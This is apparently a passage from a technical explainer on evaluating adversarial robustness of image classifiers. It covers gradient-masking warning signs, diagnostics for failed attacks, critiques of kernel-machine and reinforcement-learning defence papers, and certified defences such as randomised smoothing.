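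Defense-GAN resisted the attacks best. The attackers first searched among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged, and found adversarial examples there. But the real defence does not always find the closest match among those outputs, so it altered these examples. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images.

The two methods that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training. Attacks on the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues left 47% accuracy, consistent with the original claim. The original evaluation had already included all the checks that Athalye and colleagues recommend. The other method, cascade adversarial training, had a claimed accuracy of only 16% at a budget of 0.015, where PGD training keeps over 70%. That claim also held, because it was based on a strong attack.

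Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen newer defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Most of the defence papers had included an attack meant to be adaptive, but it was incomplete or badly matched to the defence. AutoAttack also exposed two of the thirteen, the k-winners-take-all network and the replacement for softmax cross-entropy.

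### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make an evaluator suspect gradient masking. Each is a comparison between two attacks with the opposite of the expected outcome.

**One-step attacks beat iterative ones.** An iterative attack can correct its direction, so it should find at least as many adversarial examples as FGSM. If it finds fewer, it probably got stuck or its steps were too small, as in the intrusion-detection tests of Rajhans and Khawarev.

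**Gradient masking is likely when black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and also has the gradients. If transferred perturbations work better, the gradients must be misleading the white-box attack. The original evaluation of thermometer encoding showed this pattern, with 80% accuracy under the white-box attack and 67% under perturbations transferred from another network.

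**An attack with no limit on perturbation size should succeed 100% of the time.** It can replace the image with one of another class, so any remaining accuracy is a failure of the attack.

**Random search can find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** It should succeed only if adversarial examples fill a fair part of the ball, in which case a gradient attack should find them easily. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 points or more. If none of 100,000 points is adversarial, adversarial examples may still exist, but we can be 95% confident that they fill less than about 0.003% of the ball.

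One sign of gradient masking is that **a larger perturbation budget does not raise the attack's success rate**. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the success rate should never fall as the budget grows, and it should rise clearly when the increase is large.

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran most of these checks on 25 CIFAR-10 networks. One published defence, adversarial interpolation, had 73.5% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8/255 and 70.0% at 16/255. For nine other published defences, doubling the budget lowered accuracy by 26 to 34 points. Adversarial interpolation also kept 4% accuracy under PGD with no limit on the budget. Both results are warning signs, and AutoAttack did reduce its accuracy at 8/255 to 39%. But PGD was stronger than FGSM, and SPSA, which estimates gradients from outputs, left 73% accuracy, about the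 same as PGD. An evaluator who had only compared PGD with FGSM and SPSA would have found nothing clearly wrong.

### Why passing proves little

The checks compare attacks with one another, so they reveal nothing if all the attacks fail together. The small three-class classifier shows what this means for flattened outputs. Suppose that FGSM and PGD start at (0, 0), and that both miss the adversarial corner within the budget of 0.5:

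| Warning sign | Saturated outputs (s = 100) | Nearly uniform outputs (s = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| One-step beats iterative | No, both fail | No, both fail |
| Black-box beats white-box | Yes, with a substitute at an ordinary scale | Yes, with a substitute at an ordinary scale |
| Unlimited budget fails | Yes, the input never moves | No, the attack succeeds above a budget of 1 |
| Random search succeeds | Yes | Yes |
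| Larger budget does not help | Yes | No, once the budget exceeds 1 |

Random search works here only because the classifier has two inputs. On an image with thousands of inputs, it would usually find no adversarial example. The nearly uniform classifier would then show only the black-box sign of gradient masking, and only if the evaluator chose the right black-box attack. An attack that searches for the highest cross-entropy loss would move toward the same wrong corner as PGD.

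Trained networks also vary in which signs they trigger. The label-smoothed network of Fu and colleagues triggered the first sign, since FGSM left less accuracy than 20 steps of PGD, and it also did badly under a transfer attack. Gomes trained a network with clipped weight gradients, and it triggered none of the signs he had taken from Athalye and colleagues. Its accuracy was 54% under FGSM, 41% under SPSA, 11.5% under PGD and zero under PGD with no limit on perturbation size, which is the expected order. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero within the ordinary limit. Gomes identified the network as masked using a sign he had added himself, a large gap in accuracy between one-step attacks and stronger ones.

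Even so, several papers treated the absence of all five signs as proof that their defences' robustness was real. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) presented parametric noise injection (PNI) as a counterexample. PNI adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns the strength of the noise during adversarial training. The original PNI paper had reported none of the five signs.

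Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them with ten steps of PGD and five restarts. They then repeated the attack with each gradient averaged over 25 random draws. These are the results at a budget of 4/255:

| Network | Unmodified images | PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 78.12% | 50.94% | Not needed |
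| With PNI, one noise level per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| With PNI, one noise level per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |

PNI seems to add about ten points, but under the better attack, networks with PNI are less robust than those without it. The same happened in all sixteen comparisons, including six with a vision transformer. One likely reason is that the noise also weakened the attack used in training, so the network trained on easier examples. The higher accuracy on unmodified images fits this explanation, since adversarial training normally lowers that accuracy.

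The noise here made PGD less effective but did not put the attacks in the wrong order. FGSM, for example, was still weaker than PGD. The signs are better at revealing severe masking than partial masking, even though partial masking can account for a defence's whole advantage. Popovic and colleagues took the claim that PNI passes the checklist from the original paper and did not rerun the checklist on their own networks, so the counterexample is slightly less direct than it looks. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the list might miss some cases.

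### Examining the attack itself

Later diagnostics look for faults in the attack run. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, proposed six indicators, each with a matching repair:

- The gradient is zero or unavailable.
- The model's predictions change at random when it sees the same input again.
- The run passes through an adversarial example but returns a later point that fails.
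- The loss is still improving when the run stops.
- A perturbation works on the substitute but not on the target.
- The attack fails even without a budget.

In the one-dimensional PGD example, one run stopped too early and another could end at a harmless point after passing through an adversarial one. The saturated three-class classifier would trigger the indicator for zero gradients. The nearly uniform classifier would trigger none of the indicators that apply to a direct attack, since its gradient is available, its predictions are stable and the run converges. The attack still fails because the loss is highest at a point that is not adversarial.

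In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test whether an attack can find an adversarial example that is known to exist. For each test image, they keep most of the network but replace its last layer with a two-class one. They train this layer to give the image one label and to give at least one other point within the perturbation budget the opposite label. An attack that often fails to find such a point is too weak to support a claim of robustness. The attacks originally used to evaluate thirteen published defences failed this test for eleven of them, while stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed.

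A pass is again weaker evidence than a failure, because the modified problem may be easier than the original. With two classes, for instance, the way cross-entropy divides its weight among the wrong classes can't misdirect an attack. The new layer's outputs also need to be about the same magnitude as the old layer's, or the change could remove the saturation that had stopped the attack.

Gomes wanted to measure the degree of masking without a strong attack, and he recommends two of the measures he tried. The first is the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations, and the second is the similarity between successive perturbations during a PGD run. A low value means the gradient at the image is a poor guide to where the attack ends up. At 8/255, the first measure was between 0.65 and 0.77 for the nine published defences that looked sound, but 0.45 for adversarial interpolation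 and 0.07 for a network that had undergone catastrophic overfitting.

However, an ordinary undefended network scored 0.06, and it had no false robustness to expose, since PGD broke it completely. The measure detects curvature, which is common in undefended networks as well as masked ones. It also fails to detect when flat outputs misdirect an attack. In the small classifier at a scale of 0.01, FGSM and PGD end at the same wrong corner, so their similarity is 1, the maximum. Another of his measures, gradient length, would be even worse for saturated models. Long gradients count as the sign of masking, so a gradient of zero would get the best possible score. Gomes acknowledges that the measures rest on intuition and experiments, and that their values depend on the network's architecture.

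### A gradient-free check on kernel classifiers

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses SPSA to check for masking. A kernel machine scores an image by measuring its similarity to each training image and multiplying each similarity by a learned weight. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models are more robust than neural networks trained without adversarial examples, and sometimes as robust as adversarially trained ones. They also tested random-feature classifiers, which approximate a kernel machine using thousands of randomly chosen wave-shaped functions of the input.

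SPSA was weaker than PGD for every type of model except random-feature classifiers based on the Laplacian kernel. The table shows accuracy on KMNIST, a benchmark of handwritten Japanese characters:

| Model | PGD, 8/255 | SPSA, 8/255 | PGD, 32/255 | SPSA, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian kernel, ridge regression | 86.67% | 89.73% | 35.47% | 72.79% |
| Laplacian kernel, logistic regression | 85.08% | 88.00% | 29.30% | 58.34% |
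| Gaussian kernel, support vector machine | 82.99% | 90.10% | 13.68% | 71.08% |
| Laplacian random features | 84.62% | 30.12% | 75.82% | 8.08% |

The last row is a clear case of masking, and Yadav and colleagues say its PGD figures should not be taken at face value. They trace the masking to the model's waves, which are drawn from a distribution that includes extremely high frequencies. A high-frequency wave can have steep slopes while barely changing the output. For example, the function x + 0.001 · sin(10,000x), used earlier to illustrate a misleading front end, has a slope that ranges from −9 to 11. SPSA instead estimates the slope by comparing two nearby points. If they lie 0.001 on either side of x, the estimate is always between about 0.46 and 1.54, so its sign is always right.

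For the other models, Yadav and colleagues take the weaker SPSA results as confirmation that there is no masking, but their SPSA attack was too weak to support this inference. It averaged only 16 random directions per step, or 32 for logistic regression. It also compared points at most 0.001 away, about a quarter of a brightness level, so it could not have detected a slope beyond even a narrow plateau. On the support vector machine at 32/255, it missed adversarial examples for at least 57% of the images. An attack that misses so many on a model with useful gradients might also miss many on a model without them.

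All their attacks also used cross-entropy, and the one they call AutoAttack is only its Auto-PGD component with that loss. The choice of loss matters for ridge regression because the model normally learns to output 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. With ten classes, the softmax turns even a perfect output into a probability of only 0.23 for the true class. If the outputs are 0.6 for the true class, 0.4 for its closest rival and 0 for the other eight, those eight get 84% of the weight in the wrong-class part of the gradient. PGD may therefore be stepping in poor directions, and SPSA would follow the same loss. A targeted attack on the margin would settle whether this inflates the results.

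Some of the kernel machines' advantage over ordinary networks is probably real. Rescaling can't explain all of it, because rescaling does not change the gradient's direction when there are only two classes, and kernel machines also did better on most two-class tasks, in one case by 70 points.

### Does reinforcement learning make classifiers robust?

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by trial and error. For each training image, the procedure draws a class at random according to the network's probabilities, or occasionally with equal chance for every class. If the drawn class is correct, training makes it more probable; otherwise the draw has no effect.

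On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network had 5% accuracy under PGD after ordinary training and 56% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy on unmodified images fell by only two to three points. Zou and colleagues also ran tests on CIFAR-100 and a 100-class version of ImageNet. They found that reinforcement learning produced smaller gradients with unstable directions.

The training rule gives little reason to expect real robustness, because nothing in it directly moves the decision boundary away from the images. Averaged over the random draws, its update for an image is the ordinary cross-entropy update multiplied by the probability of drawing the correct class. The update is therefore almost full size for images the network already classifies correctly and confidently, and very small for images it gets badly wrong.

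Successful transfer attacks, the second warning sign, confirm the suspicion of gradient masking. Zou and colleagues report that adversarial examples computed on ordinarily trained networks also fool the networks trained with reinforcement learning, and they concede that the adversarial regions persist. The 56% therefore largely measures how badly PGD works on the network, and an attacker who can train an ordinary network on the same data can get around the defence.

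Their account of why PGD fails is only partly convincing. They argue that small gradients limit the size of each step, but the length of a nonzero gradient does not affect PGD's step size. The gradients' unstable directions are a more plausible cause. Randomness was used only in training, so the finished network always gives the same output for a given input, and averaging over random draws would not help. Rescaling the logits and attacking the margin between them would show how much of the effect comes from the softmax.

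The stronger claim is for reinforcement learning combined with adversarial training. This combination had 36.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, compared with 24.87% for adversarial training with ordinary learning. Zou and colleagues report that it also did better under AutoAttack, transfer attacks and Square Attack. Not all of those attacks depend on the network's own gradients, so these results are better evidence than PGD alone. Part of the gain over their own baseline may well be real.

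The size of that part remains uncertain. Flat outputs most easily weaken attacks that use cross-entropy loss, and the paper's thesis is that reinforcement learning makes gradients less useful. The baseline was also trained on one-step FGSM examples, which are weak training material. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.75% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, although it is a different and probably larger network. A fairer test would run adaptive attacks on both versions, transfer the perturbations in both directions and count an image as robust only if every attack on it fails.

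### What a certificate can settle

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a given image alters the prediction. It therefore covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no number of failed attacks can do. Athalye and colleagues excluded two defences that came with proofs from their study.

The small classifier's logits are linear, so its margins and their gradients are enough to prove that no attack with a budget below about 0.43 can change its prediction at (0, 0). Rescaling the logits doesn't change this limit, so flattening the outputs this way can't produce a false certificate.

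For a deep network, the simplest method computes the range of values each unit can take, layer by layer. This is fast, but the resulting bounds can be far too loose. Suppose the margin is 1 + u − v, where units u and v always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1.5. The margin is then always 1. But because the method treats the two ranges separately, it must allow for u = 0 and v = 1.5, which gives a margin of −0.5, so it can't certify the image. Neither a failed proof nor a failed attack shows whether an adversarial example exists.

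Exact methods avoid this by checking each case separately, but every ReLU unit that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so fifty such units give up to about 10¹⁵. On small networks, exact methods can show how often an attack misses adversarial examples. For the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues verified, PGD had missed them for fewer than 1% of the digits.

Randomised smoothing works on larger networks because it needs only the network's outputs. The method classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability at least p on noisy copies, the answer can't change within an L2 distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

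Suppose σ is 0.25 and all of 100,000 noisy copies of a small colour picture get the same answer. With 99.9% confidence, p is then at least 0.99993, which guarantees that the answer won't change within an L2 distance of about 0.95. A max-norm change of ε to the picture's 3,072 values can have an L2 length of up to 55.4ε, so the guarantee covers a max-norm budget of only about 4.4/255. Reaching 8/255 with the same number of copies would take nearly twice as much noise, which makes the picture much harder to classify. The certificate also applies to the vote over noisy copies and not to the original network, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to classify many noisy copies of every image.
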